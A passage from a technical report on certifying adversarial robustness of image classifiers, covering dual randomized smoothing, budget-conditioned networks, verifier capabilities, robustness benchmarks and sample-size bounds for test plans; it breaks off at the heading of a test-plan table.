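Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, acknowledge the soundness objection but answer it unconvincingly. Their method uses a small network to compute a noise level and a fixed offset for every pixel from the image. The proof assumes that these values are computed from the clean image and stay the same for all its altered copies, but a deployed defender sees only the altered copy and has to compute the values from that.

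In an extreme case, the small network could use the offset to write the label predicted by an ordinary, fragile classifier into the image as a strong pattern. The main classifier can read this pattern through the noise, so nearly every vote agrees and the computed radius is as large as sampling allows. But an attacker who fools the fragile classifier changes the pattern and therefore the final label. Hong and colleagues report 65% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, where no other method in their comparison exceeds 23%. But that figure isn't a guarantee for a classifier that recomputes its noise for each input. Their versions that use one noise pattern for all images avoid this problem.

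### The dual smoothing theorem

Sun and colleagues certify the choice of noise level σ as well as the label. Dual randomized smoothing uses two smoothed models. The first, the variance estimator, chooses σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The second classifies the image with noise at that level.

The estimator is an ordinary smoothed classifier whose classes are the values of σ. Its own noise level, σₑ, is fixed, so the usual theorem gives a radius R_σ within which its choice can't change. The classifier, with σ held at the chosen value, has a radius R_c within which the label can't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two:

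$$R=\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c).$$

The proof is short. Write g(x, σ) for the label that the second model gives to x at noise level σ. For any altered image x′ closer to x than R,

$$g(x',\sigma(x'))=g(x',\sigma(x))=g(x,\sigma(x)).$$

The first equality holds because the estimator chooses the same σ for x′ as for x, and the second because the classifier is robust at that σ. If the estimator's radius is wrong with probability at most β and the classifier's with probability at most α, the final radius is wrong with probability at most α + β, whether or not the two failures are independent. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

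Suppose the estimator uses σₑ = 1 and chooses σ = 0.5 for at least 70% of the noisy copies of an image. Then R_σ = Φ⁻¹(0.70), or 0.52. If at least 90% of the copies at σ = 0.5 get the label "cat", R_c is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52. A change of length 0.6 could not alter the label if σ stayed at 0.5, but it might make the estimator switch to 0.25 or 1.0, where the label could be different. If the estimator chose 0.5 for at least 80% of the copies, R_σ would rise to 0.84 and the final radius to 0.64. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.0005, the total failure probability is at most 0.001.

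Dividing the failure probability in this way barely reduces the classifier's certified radius. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, with 100,000 copies and 80% agreement at σ = 1, the radius fell from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

The theorem resolves the soundness objection. Inside the certified ball, the clean image and all its altered copies get the same σ and therefore the same smoothed classifier. The certificate also covers attacks on the estimator within the final radius. As with ordinary smoothing, an attacker may still cause an abstention, but here it can happen in either of two votes.

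Dual smoothing seems to avoid the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found because it keeps σ constant inside each ball, while letting it change freely outside. Sun and colleagues instead credit their proof technique, which is based on Lipschitz continuity. But when σ is the same at the two points being compared, Súkeník and colleagues' analysis reduces to the original smoothing theorem and gives the same radius, so dual smoothing satisfies their restriction inside each ball.

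This approach suits a selector that estimates how much noise an image tolerates, but not one that estimates attack strength. An attack detector should give different outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy, so its output can't be constant over the ball. Dual smoothing aims to give each image the largest certified radius it can, and it never estimates attack strength.

The theorem also rules out a σ that varies smoothly with the input, so any selector that isn't constant must have boundaries where σ jumps. Images close to a boundary get only a small certified radius.

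### Training the estimator

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues compute the certified radius of each training image at every σ on the list. They turn these radii into soft labels that weight each σ in proportion to the exponential of its radius. The loss therefore penalizes the estimator only slightly for choosing a σ almost as good as the best. A second loss term trains it to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an image, which enlarges R_σ. They then fine-tune the classifier on images with noise at the levels the estimator chose.

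On CIFAR-10, the whole process took about 19.5 hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card. On ImageNet, computing the radii alone took 42 hours on 128 cards. The process could probably use much less compute, because training the estimator on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images changed the results little.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues compare dual smoothing with the diffusion-based denoised smoothing of Carlini and colleagues at a fixed σ, and with the 2023 cascade. The certified accuracies below, in per cent, are for ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies in each vote:

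| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.25 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Cascade, fine-tuned | Dual | Dual, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.61 | 73.49 | 47.98 | 76.51 | 68.91 | 71.12 |
| 0.25 | 73.90 | 62.23 | 39.85 | 54.78 | 55.45 | 58.93 |
| 0.5 | 57.02 | 49.46 | 32.17 | 39.15 | 41.62 | 46.55 |
| 0.75 | 35.30 | 38.20 | 25.16 | 28.46 | 29.48 | 35.42 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 28.58 | 19.34 | 21.33 | 20.26 | 25.75 |
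| 1.25 | 0 | 19.54 | 14.49 | 15.95 | 13.29 | 18.35 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 11.22 | 10.30 | 11.40 | 7.95 | 12.22 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 7.32 | 7.91 | 4.70 | 8.20 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.89 | 5.31 | 3.45 | 6.18 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 3.35 | 3.63 | 2.40 | 4.35 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.15 | 2.34 | 1.70 | 2.96 |

The fine-tuned version beats fixed σ = 1.0 at every radius, by 23 points at radius zero and 0.8 points at 2.5. No fixed σ in the table both reaches 71% at radius zero and certifies any images at radius 2.0, so the paper's claim to have overcome the limit of a single σ holds in that sense.

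The gain over a model with σ fixed at 0.5 is much smaller. That simpler model is ahead by 1.2 to 3.3 points at radii up to 1.25, even without fine-tuning. Its certified accuracy is zero at 1.75 because 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 1.6. The usual 100,000 copies would raise that limit to 1.9. A defender who cares mainly about radii up to 1.25 would do better with σ fixed at 0.5.

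A perfect estimator with an unlimited radius would match or beat the best fixed σ at every radius, because it would give each image its largest available radius. Without fine-tuning, dual smoothing does worse than the best fixed σ at all eleven radii. The estimator's wrong choices and limited radius therefore outweigh the benefit of varying σ.

Adding 0.75 to the list of σ values lowered certified accuracy at every radius, for instance from 41.28% to 35.03% at radius 0.5. Sun and colleagues suspect that a longer list makes it harder for the estimator both to choose correctly and to certify its choice at a large radius. A list of only 0.25 and 0.5 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 48.42% but certified nothing at radius 1.75 or beyond.

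The fine-tuned version beats the cascade, the only earlier method with a varying σ in this comparison, at every radius except zero. It leads by 7.4 points at 0.5, 7.0 at 0.75 and 4.4 at 1.0. Hong and colleagues list 45% at a radius of 1.0 for the method that memorizes regions, well above the 25.75% for dual smoothing. The underlying classifiers differ, so we can't tell from these two figures which way of choosing σ is better.

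Dual smoothing took 22.58 seconds on average to certify an image, about 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The cascade averaged 20.21 seconds, but took about 42 seconds for images that went through all three noise levels.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, dual smoothing chose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
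| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Fixed σ = 0.5 outperforms dual smoothing at the first four radii, and fixed σ = 1.0 does so at radius 2.0. Dual smoothing still gives the most even coverage of any single model in the table, as it trails the best fixed σ by 1.2 to 10 points. Its large lead over the cascade is hard to interpret because the cascade's figures come from an earlier paper that used a different classifier.

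### Routing among expert models

The theorem allows the second model to be a different network at each σ, so the estimator can route each image to an expert model trained for the chosen noise level. The certificate stays the same, except that the expert's radius replaces R_c. This again uses a set of specialists, but the choice among them is certified and doesn't require knowing the attack strength.

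Sun and colleagues tested two experts on CIFAR-10, one for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0. They first used the same off-the-shelf smoothing model for both, then switched to a fine-tuned model at 0.25 and a model trained for large radii at 1.0, which improved the certified accuracy curve. Replacing an expert requires retraining only the router. But the router can't improve an expert, so certified accuracy on the images sent to an expert can't exceed that expert's own certified accuracy on them.

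Before dual smoothing, Mueller, Balunović and Vechev (2021) combined a standard network with a robust one, using a router they certified by deterministic methods. Their system could choose between only two models and was designed for a perturbation budget fixed in advance. A smoothed router can choose among more models, and it can be much larger because smoothing works with any network.

The experts need not use smoothing either. Sun and colleagues suggest using a smoothed router to choose among models with deterministic certificates, but leave this to future work. Such a router could also choose among TCN's settings, though TCN's budgets are in ℓ∞ and the router's radius is in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 0.43, so with σₑ = 1 about 67% of the router's votes would have to agree. At 8/255, about 96% would have to. Each TCN setting would also need its own certificate,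 but Hou and Liu tested the settings only with attacks.

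## What a certificate for a conditioned model must state

A certificate for an ordinary network specifies the image, the norm and the budget. A certificate for a conditioned model must also specify the setting, because each setting gives a different classifier. As of October 2026, no certificate appears to have been published for a network conditioned on its budget. The definitions, examples and calculations below are original to this report unless they name a source.

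### Three different claims

Write f(x′, s) for the label that a conditioned model gives to an image x′ at setting s. For an image x with correct label y, a certifier could claim any of the following:

- The fixed-setting claim: at one setting s₀, f(x′, s₀) = y for every x′ within ε of x.
- The range claim: f(x′, s) = y for every x′ within ε of x and every setting s from a to b.
- The matched claim: for every budget e from 0 to E, f(x′, e) = y for every x′ within e of x.

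Any existing verifier can check the fixed-setting claim, because TCN with a fixed setting is an ordinary network. In practice, TCN would probably need certified training first, because De Palma's verifier could prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks.

The phrase "robust at every budget" suggests the matched claim, but a proof at one setting doesn't establish it. Suppose a verifier proves TCN robust at setting 8/255 against all changes up to 8/255. The proof also covers the smaller range of changes up to 6/255 at that setting, but it doesn't cover any change at setting 6/255, where the scales and shifts are different. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) gives a condition under which a proof carries over to a slightly altered network. That condition allows changes only to the last layer's weights, within a calculated limit, while TCN rescales channels throughout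 the network.

For the same reason, accuracy at matched settings need not fall steadily as the budget grows. A conditioned model that answered "cat" to everything at setting 6/255 would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images there, and it could still reach 45% at 8/255. Such a rise may be real in a conditioned model, though in an ordinary network it would mean the attack was weak.

Proving the range claim for all settings from 0 to E, at budget E, would also prove the matched claim, but it is stronger than necessary because it covers attacks of size E at setting 0. A certifier can instead cut the range into short segments and prove the range claim for each one, using the segment's upper end as the budget. With eight equal segments up to 8/255, the budget in each proof exceeds the matched budget by at most 1/255.

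### Treating the setting as another input

To prove the range claim, a verifier can treat the setting as one more bounded input. This adds a difficulty, because when the setting varies, TCN multiplies a channel value by a scale, and the verifier knows only an interval for each. At a fixed setting, the network multiplies its neurons only by known weights. The product of the channel value and the scale can lie anywhere between the smallest and the largest of the four products of the intervals' endpoints.

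The one-input network from the section on bound propagation shows what this does to a certificate. Multiply its first term by a scale s that can take any value from 0.9 to 1.1:

$$m(x,s)=s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-0.5 .$$

Around x = 2, the first term is at least 0.9(2 − ε) and the second is at most 1 + ε. The interval bound on the margin is therefore

$$0.9(2-\varepsilon)-(1+\varepsilon)-0.5=0.3-1.9\varepsilon ,$$

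which is positive only for ε below 0.158. With s fixed at 1, the certified radius was 0.25.

The true joint radius is much larger. ReLU(x) is never negative, so the margin is smallest at s = 0.9 for every x. There it equals 0.5 − 0.1x for x above 1, which stays positive until x = 5. For x between 0 and 1 it equals 0.9x − 0.5, which reaches zero at about x = 0.556. The prediction therefore holds for every s in the range and every change to x smaller than 1.44. Letting the scale vary lowers the true radius by 4%, from 1.5 to 1.44, but lowers the radius provable with interval bounds by 37%.

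Linear bounds avoid this loss. If s is at least l and a neuron's value h is at least k, then (s − l)(h − k) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound on the product that is linear in both variables:

$$s\,h\;\ge\; l\,h+k\,s-l\,k .$$

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives upper and lower bounds of this form for attention layers, which multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. In the example, this bound on the product and the earlier upper line for ReLU(x − 1) together certify a positive margin up to ε = 1.44, the full joint radius.

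### One setting, many scales

In TCN, one number determines the scale of every channel, so all the scales change together. A verifier that gives each scale a separate interval loses this connection. Suppose the same s multiplies both terms of the example:

$$m(x,s)=s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-0.5 .$$

The true joint radius is again 1.44. If the two scales could vary separately, an attacker could choose 0.9 for the first and 1.1 for the second, and the margin would reach zero at x = 3. Even a perfect verifier could not then certify a radius above 1.

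Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, measured the effect of this mistake in a neural network that decodes images sent by radio. An error in the receiver rotates all the incoming signals by the same unknown angle. For angles up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 19 cases as safe when it used a separate interval for each signal, and 192 when it treated the rotation as one shared disturbance.

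Splitting the setting's range into segments also increases the certified radius, and it takes fairly little compute because the setting is a single number. With interval bounds and separate scales, the last example has a certified radius of 0.10. Two segments raise this to 0.158 and four to 0.189. More segments cannot raise it above 0.222, the radius that interval bounds give at s = 0.9 alone, because the remaining slack comes from x.

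In proofs about rotated images, splitting the range of angles into smaller segments takes more computing time and helps only up to a point. *STR-Cert* (2024) cites an earlier method that needed about 300 segments to certify one MNIST digit for rotations between −45 and 65 degrees. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) reports that, with the older verifier FGV, smaller segments slightly raised the share of certified images and then stopped helping, while computing time grew rapidly.

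### What existing verifiers can handle

A verifier for TCN would have to handle products, as well as the sines and cosines that encode the setting. α,β-CROWN already supports both. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended its branch and bound to split the range of any neuron that feeds such an operation, including at points other than zero.

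They tested the new method on vision transformers with one or two layers at a budget of 1/255. PGD had found no counterexample for 300 of the test cases. α,β-CROWN proved 22 of these without branch and bound, 235 when it split only the ReLUs, and 242 with the new method. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in the ReLUs rather than the products. This is mildly encouraging for TCN, which adds products to an ordinary ReLU network.

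Sines are harder to verify when a network uses them throughout. On a small network with sine in place of ReLU, the method raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100, but with layers five times as wide it produced only 22. TCN applies sines and cosines only to the setting, so they should make verification less difficult than in those networks.

Verifiers based on convex optimization suit the task less well. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) notes that the products in attention layers are hard to express as convex optimization problems, and uses bound propagation for them instead.

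Work on brightness and contrast changes is a closer parallel. A contrast factor α and a brightness shift β turn a pixel value v into αv + β, and TCN applies the same operation to its channels. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds each pixel by several linear functions of α, β and the parameters of a rotation, scaling, shear or translation. The method fits these functions at sampled parameter values, then computes the largest possible error between the samples and moves the bounds to allow for it. It settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. A certifier could bound TCN's scales in the same way, as functions of the setting. Because the scales don't depend on the image, the same bounds would work for the whole test set.

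A cruder approach gives every weight in the network its own interval. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) lets the input and all the weights vary at once, though it certifies the network's gradients and not its labels. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends CROWN to interval weights, and notes that an interval that includes zero doesn't determine which of a neuron's two lines the verifier should use. Few such methods exist. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) compares its main method with a second one developed for the purpose, because a literature search found nothing comparable. All these methods would treat TCN's scales as independent, which makes the bounds looser than necessary.

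### The space between tested settings

Tests at a few settings may reveal nothing about the settings between them. Let the scale s in the first example depend on the setting e through one Fourier feature:

$$s(e)=0.85+0.15\cos(2\pi\cdot 255\,e).$$

At the five training budgets (0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), the scale is exactly 1 and the margin at x = 2 is 0.5, so the network passes. At 4.5/255, the scale is 0.7 and the margin is 2 × 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the network misclassifies x = 2 even without an attack.

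A high frequency also makes a proof require more computation. At this frequency, a certifier may need 76 segments between 0 and 8/255 to keep the scale from varying by more than 0.1 within any segment, while 10 are enough at one eighth of the frequency. Hou and Liu don't report how widely TCN's random frequencies are spread, so a certifier would need the trained model to find out how fast the scales can change. Even with low frequencies, the scales can change quickly, because the small network that produces them can itself be steep.

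*COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine cameras with other sensors, for vehicles that turn or move by a bounded amount. To prove a result for the whole range of movement, it evaluates a finite grid of positions, then subtracts a bound on how much the result can change between neighbouring points. For a conditioned model, such a bound would have to cover the encoding as well as the layers that use it.

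For OAT, a certifier can't prove anything about an untrained λ until someone specifies its vector. OAT also switches normalization at λ = 0, which makes it harder to certify a range that includes 0. In the earlier example, a channel has mean 0 under one normalization and mean 4 under the other, so a value of 2 becomes either 2 or −2, and an interval that covers both settings has to include everything in between. The certifier should certify λ = 0 separately and start the range just above it.

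### Allowing only a finite list of settings

A simpler solution is for the maker to allow only the settings 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The program then rounds the expected attack strength up to the next allowed setting, as Hou and Liu did in their test on unseen budgets. It rejects anything above 8/255.

The certifier then needs four ordinary proofs per image, one for each nonzero setting with the budget equal to that setting, and a check that the label is correct at setting 0. These cover every expected attack strength from 0 to 8/255. If the operator expects 3/255, the program uses setting 4/255, whose proof also covers changes of 3/255. The proofs don't involve products of intervals, sines or segments. The maker can compute the five sets of scales and shifts in advance and leave the encoding out of the released program.

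The guarantee depends on the operator's estimate of the attacker's budget. If the operator expects 1/255 and the attacker uses 3/255, the proof for setting 1/255 doesn't apply. A certificate should pair each setting with its own budget, for example, "At setting 4/255, the label of this image stays the same under every ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255." "Robust up to 8/255" would be misleading, because it holds only at the largest setting.

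If the setting may change during use, the certifier should also report the share of images with a proof at every listed setting, because two settings could each have proofs for 45% of the images with no images in common.

### Who controls the setting

The right claim also depends on who can change the setting once the model is in use:

| Who or what chooses the setting | What the certifier must prove |
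|---|---|
| The maker, once, before release | The fixed-setting claim |
| The operator, from a finite list | The fixed-setting claim for each listed value, at its own budget |
| The operator, from a continuous range, to match the expected attack | The matched claim over that range |
| A program, from the input | The range claim for every setting the program could choose, or a certificate for the choice itself |
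| Anyone who can also alter the image | The range claim for every possible setting, at the full budget |

If a program chooses the setting from the input, the choice counts as part of the attack unless the program is a certified selector, such as the one in dual smoothing. This would apply to Wang and colleagues' hypothetical self-driving car if it chose its setting from its camera images.

An attacker with direct access to the setting, perhaps through a configuration file, is more dangerous still. Batten and colleagues count every permitted rotation angle and brightness level as part of the attack, and a certifier should treat an exposed setting in the same way. An image then counts as robust only if it survives every allowed change at every allowed setting, so robust accuracy can't exceed that of the weakest setting:

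$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{joint}}(\varepsilon)\le \min_{s}\mathrm{RA}_{s}(\varepsilon).$$

For TCN on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PGD at 8/255 leaves 11.68% accuracy at setting 0, so no verifier could certify more than 11.68% of the test images at that budget if attackers can choose the setting. If the maker fixes the setting at 8/255, the limit is 25.28%, TCN's accuracy there under AutoAttack. Claiming anything above 11.68% requires evidence that attackers can't change the setting, which has to come from inspecting the deployed system, for example its access controls.

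## Testing a range of budgets, settings and inputs

Verifiers can prove little about adversarially trained networks, so anyone certifying a model like TCN must also rely on attacks and decide how many budgets, settings and inputs to test.

### Crossing robustness curves

Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets. Their results, converted from errors to robust accuracy in per cent, are:

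| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| KW, which trains on a provable bound | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| MMR + AT, which adds wide margins to adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| MMR-UNIV, which widens margins in several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Researchers commonly use budgets in this range for CIFAR-10, so a paper that tested only one budget could have recommended either adversarial training or KW.

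Crossings like these can happen at any budget. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which classifier A is more robust at every budget in the first list and classifier B is more robust at every budget in the second.

The proof puts the data on a line, as in this small example. Inputs at −17 and −11 have label 0, and inputs at 13 and 15 have label 1. Classifier A switches from 0 to 1 at −10 and classifier B switches at 10, so both label all four inputs correctly. The two inputs nearest A's boundary are 1 and 7 away from it, and the two nearest B's are 3 and 5 away. At a budget of 2, A is robust on 75% of inputs and B on 100%. At a budget of 6, A is still robust on 75%, but B on only 50%. Moving the inputs near one boundary changes only that classifier's curve at these budgets, so one can choose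 where the curves cross.

Curves measured on real networks are less erratic. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 networks at ten budgets each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. But under ℓ∞ they found only one pair whose order reversed beyond the customary budget. Some changes of rank also mean little. Three of the ImageNet networks had 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0% robust accuracy at the customary budget, measured on 1,000 images, so the top two differed by one image.

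Attacks have the same problem as defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that an attack may work well at one budget and poorly at another.

### Nine attack types at twenty strengths

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested far more widely than most studies, running nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 CIFAR-10 networks, or 2,880 evaluations in all. Three types were norm-bounded, with budgets up to 0.1 in ℓ∞ (about 25/255), 2.5 in ℓ2 and 30 in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes). Two moved pixels, one shifted colours, and two altered the image in its JPEG-compressed form. The ninth used LPIPS, a distance computed by another network, which matches human judgement better than a norm does.

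Accuracies under such different attacks are hard to compare, because some attacks are harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore trained three small networks against each attack and used their average accuracy as a reference. A model's competitiveness ratio for attack P is

$$\mathrm{CR}(P)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the model under }P}{\text{reference accuracy under }P}.$$

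A model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the reference accuracy is 60%. The benchmark ranks models in two ways, by their average score over all the attacks and by their lowest score.

The highest average score, 67.76, came from a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, which has 88.87% clean accuracy. The highest worst-case score was only 3.30, from a network trained on LPIPS attacks, which has only 72.47% clean accuracy. Since the reference can't exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means that some attack reduces accuracy to 3.3% or less, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

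The attacks that moved pixels were generally the hardest to resist. No model averaged more than 38.48 against one of these, the elastic attack. In further experiments with LPIPS training, a million synthetic images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones on both measures, which is the opposite of the usual result for a single known attack.

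Another metric, the stability constant, measures how suddenly a model fails. It compares each attack from the model's training range with every attack of nearly the same difficulty, where difficulty is the reference networks' error. If the reference error rises from 40% to 42% between two attacks while the model's accuracy falls from 50% to 30%, the ratio of the change in accuracy to the change in difficulty is 10. The stability constant is the largest such ratio. It is useful for studying what happens just beyond the training budget, but when two attacks are almost equally difficult, the denominator is close to zero, so a small difference in accuracy can produce a huge constant.

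To save time, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and ran the colour attack and one of the two pixel-moving attacks for only 20 steps. The accuracies they report are therefore probably somewhat too high. None of the 16 models takes a budget as input. A model that did would need all 180 attacks at each setting, or 900 for five settings.

Scionis and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tests budgets at finer intervals and includes ImageNet, but has no colour or pixel-moving attacks. It covers ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 (the number of changed values). Accuracy differs greatly between norms. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first in ℓ∞ has 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 9.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 12.

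### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD and most of AutoAttack look for any error within a given budget, so a curve with 20 points needs up to 20 runs. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and the sizes of those changes give the whole curve.

The version of PGD that Scionis and colleagues adapted for this purpose works as follows:

1. It estimates from the gradient how far away the decision boundary is, and uses that as its first radius.
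2. It takes a PGD step within the radius.
3. If the changed image fools the network, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful change so far. If not, it enlarges the radius.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, with ever smaller adjustments, and returns the smallest successful change.

Binary search with an ordinary attack can also find the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, and Dai and colleagues used this method. With 20 strengths to search, five runs per image are enough, provided that an attack that succeeds at one strength also succeeds at every larger one.

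Adding a limit to an attack sometimes raises its success rate in practice, although it could never help a perfect attacker. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested attacks under a fixed ℓ1 budget, with and without a cap on the change to each single value. Against one vision transformer on ImageNet, an attack succeeded on 63.50% of images without the cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search had missed adversarial examples within its budget.

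*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave clearly different results. Many implementations return the last adversarial example they reached instead of the one with the smallest perturbation, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

Each attack fails on some images where others succeed, so Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the smallest distance found for each image. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. With 12,000 queries per image, their ℓ∞ combination was at least as close as AutoAttack to the lowest known curve on 10 of 13 networks that they hadn't used to design it. AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average at the usual budget alone, so a certifier has good reason to run both.

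The combination comes in three sizes, and a larger one can lower the curve but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues therefore save time by rejecting a new model at once if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000. This is sensible but doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because a better attack could still lower the established model's curve.

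### How many inputs a fixed model needs

A test set is a sample of the inputs a model will receive, so the measured curve differs somewhat from the curve for the whole population. Testing more budgets does not increase this error, because every point on the curve comes from the same list of distances.

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the relevant inequality in 1956, and Massart found its best constant in 1990. Let R(ε) be the robust accuracy over the whole population and R̂(ε) the share measured on n independent inputs. Then

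$$P\Big(\sup_{\varepsilon}\big|\hat R(\varepsilon)-R(\varepsilon)\big|>t\Big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The supremum is the largest gap between the two curves at any budget. Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for t gives the margin

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, t is 0.0136, so we can be 95% confident that the measured curve is within 1.36 percentage points of the population's curve at every ε simultaneously. The usual margin for one budget chosen in advance is at most 0.98 points. With 1,000 images, the number that Scionis and colleagues used, the margin for the whole curve is 4.3 points.

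Nobody knows the exact distances, but certified radii bound them from below and minimum-norm attacks bound them from above. A certifier can draw both curves, then shift the certified one down and the attacked one up by the margin. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side gives the same margin of 1.36 points. Suppose that, at some budget, 45% of 10,000 inputs are proven robust and 60% survive the attacks. The population's robust accuracy at that budget is then between 43.6% and 61.4%. The gap between proofs and attacks accounts for 15 of the 17.7 points in that range, so better proofs or attacks would narrow it much more than extra inputs would.

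Smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the radii for the lower curve directly. A verifier needs a binary search, which takes at most four runs per image to find the largest provable budget from 0 to 8/255 in steps of 1/255.

The inequality requires that the inputs be independent draws from the population that the claim is about, and that the model be final before anyone sees its results on them. The CIFAR-10 test images no longer meet the second condition, because researchers have for years used them to choose between methods. Dai and colleagues, for example, kept whichever version of each reference network had the highest robust accuracy on the test set. A certifier should collect fresh inputs and withhold them from the model's maker.

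### One curve for each setting

With its setting fixed, a conditioned model is an ordinary classifier with one robustness curve. For k allowed settings, the certifier needs k curves and has to share the chance of error among them:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

With five settings and 10,000 inputs, the margin is 1.63 points, only slightly more than with one setting. With 100 settings, it would be only 2.04 points. The same inputs can be used for every setting, because the calculation doesn't require the curves to be independent.

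The attacks have to run separately at each setting, so computing time is proportional to the number of settings, k. At 12,000 queries per image, testing 10,000 images at five settings takes 600 million queries. Hou and Liu's table for TCN, which covers five settings and five attack strengths under 20-step PGD, takes about 10 million queries for the same number of images. A certifier could start with 4,000 queries per image and continue only if the model still looks good enough.

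The certifier can also measure robustness to an attacker who controls the setting by taking the smallest of each input's five distances. If an image has distances of 1.5, 3, 4, 5 and 7, in units of 1/255, this attacker needs a change of only 1.5. These smallest distances form a sixth curve without extra computation, and the margin for all six curves becomes 1.66 points. Similarly, the smallest of the five certified radii gives a lower bound on the change this attacker needs.

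For a continuous range of settings, no number of such curves replaces a joint proof over the setting and the input.

### Testing cells separately

A simpler plan treats each combination of setting and budget as a cell and sets a limit on its failure rate. If the true failure rate in a cell is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent inputs is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 inputs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. Allowing one failure requires 473 inputs, and a limit of 0.1% with no failures allowed requires 2,995.

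Five settings and five budgets make 25 cells. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the certifier divides the 5% chance of error by 25. Each cell then has to satisfy

$$0.99^{\,n}\le\frac{0.05}{25}=0.002 ,$$

which requires 619 inputs. The cells can share the same 619 inputs, but the attacks have to run on them 25 times, or 15,475 runs in total.

Most of these runs are unnecessary because the budgets are nested. At a fixed setting, the failure rate at 8/255 is at least as high as at any smaller budget, so a limit on the failure rate at 8/255 also applies to the four smaller budgets. That leaves five cells to test, one for each setting, and 459 inputs are enough.

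No current CIFAR-10 classifier would pass a zero-failure test at 8/255, since attacks fool even the top model on RobustBench on more than a quarter of the images. Zero-failure tests suit claims that should almost always hold, such as that a label doesn't change within its certified radius. If attacks on 299 randomly chosen certificates find no counterexample, we can be 95% confident that the same attacks would succeed on fewer than 1% of such certificates. This helps check a verifier for programming errors, though a weak attack can miss a false certificate.

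### A test plan

The plan below is for an image classifier with five allowed settings (0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and a claim of ℓ∞ robustness at each.

| Test | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
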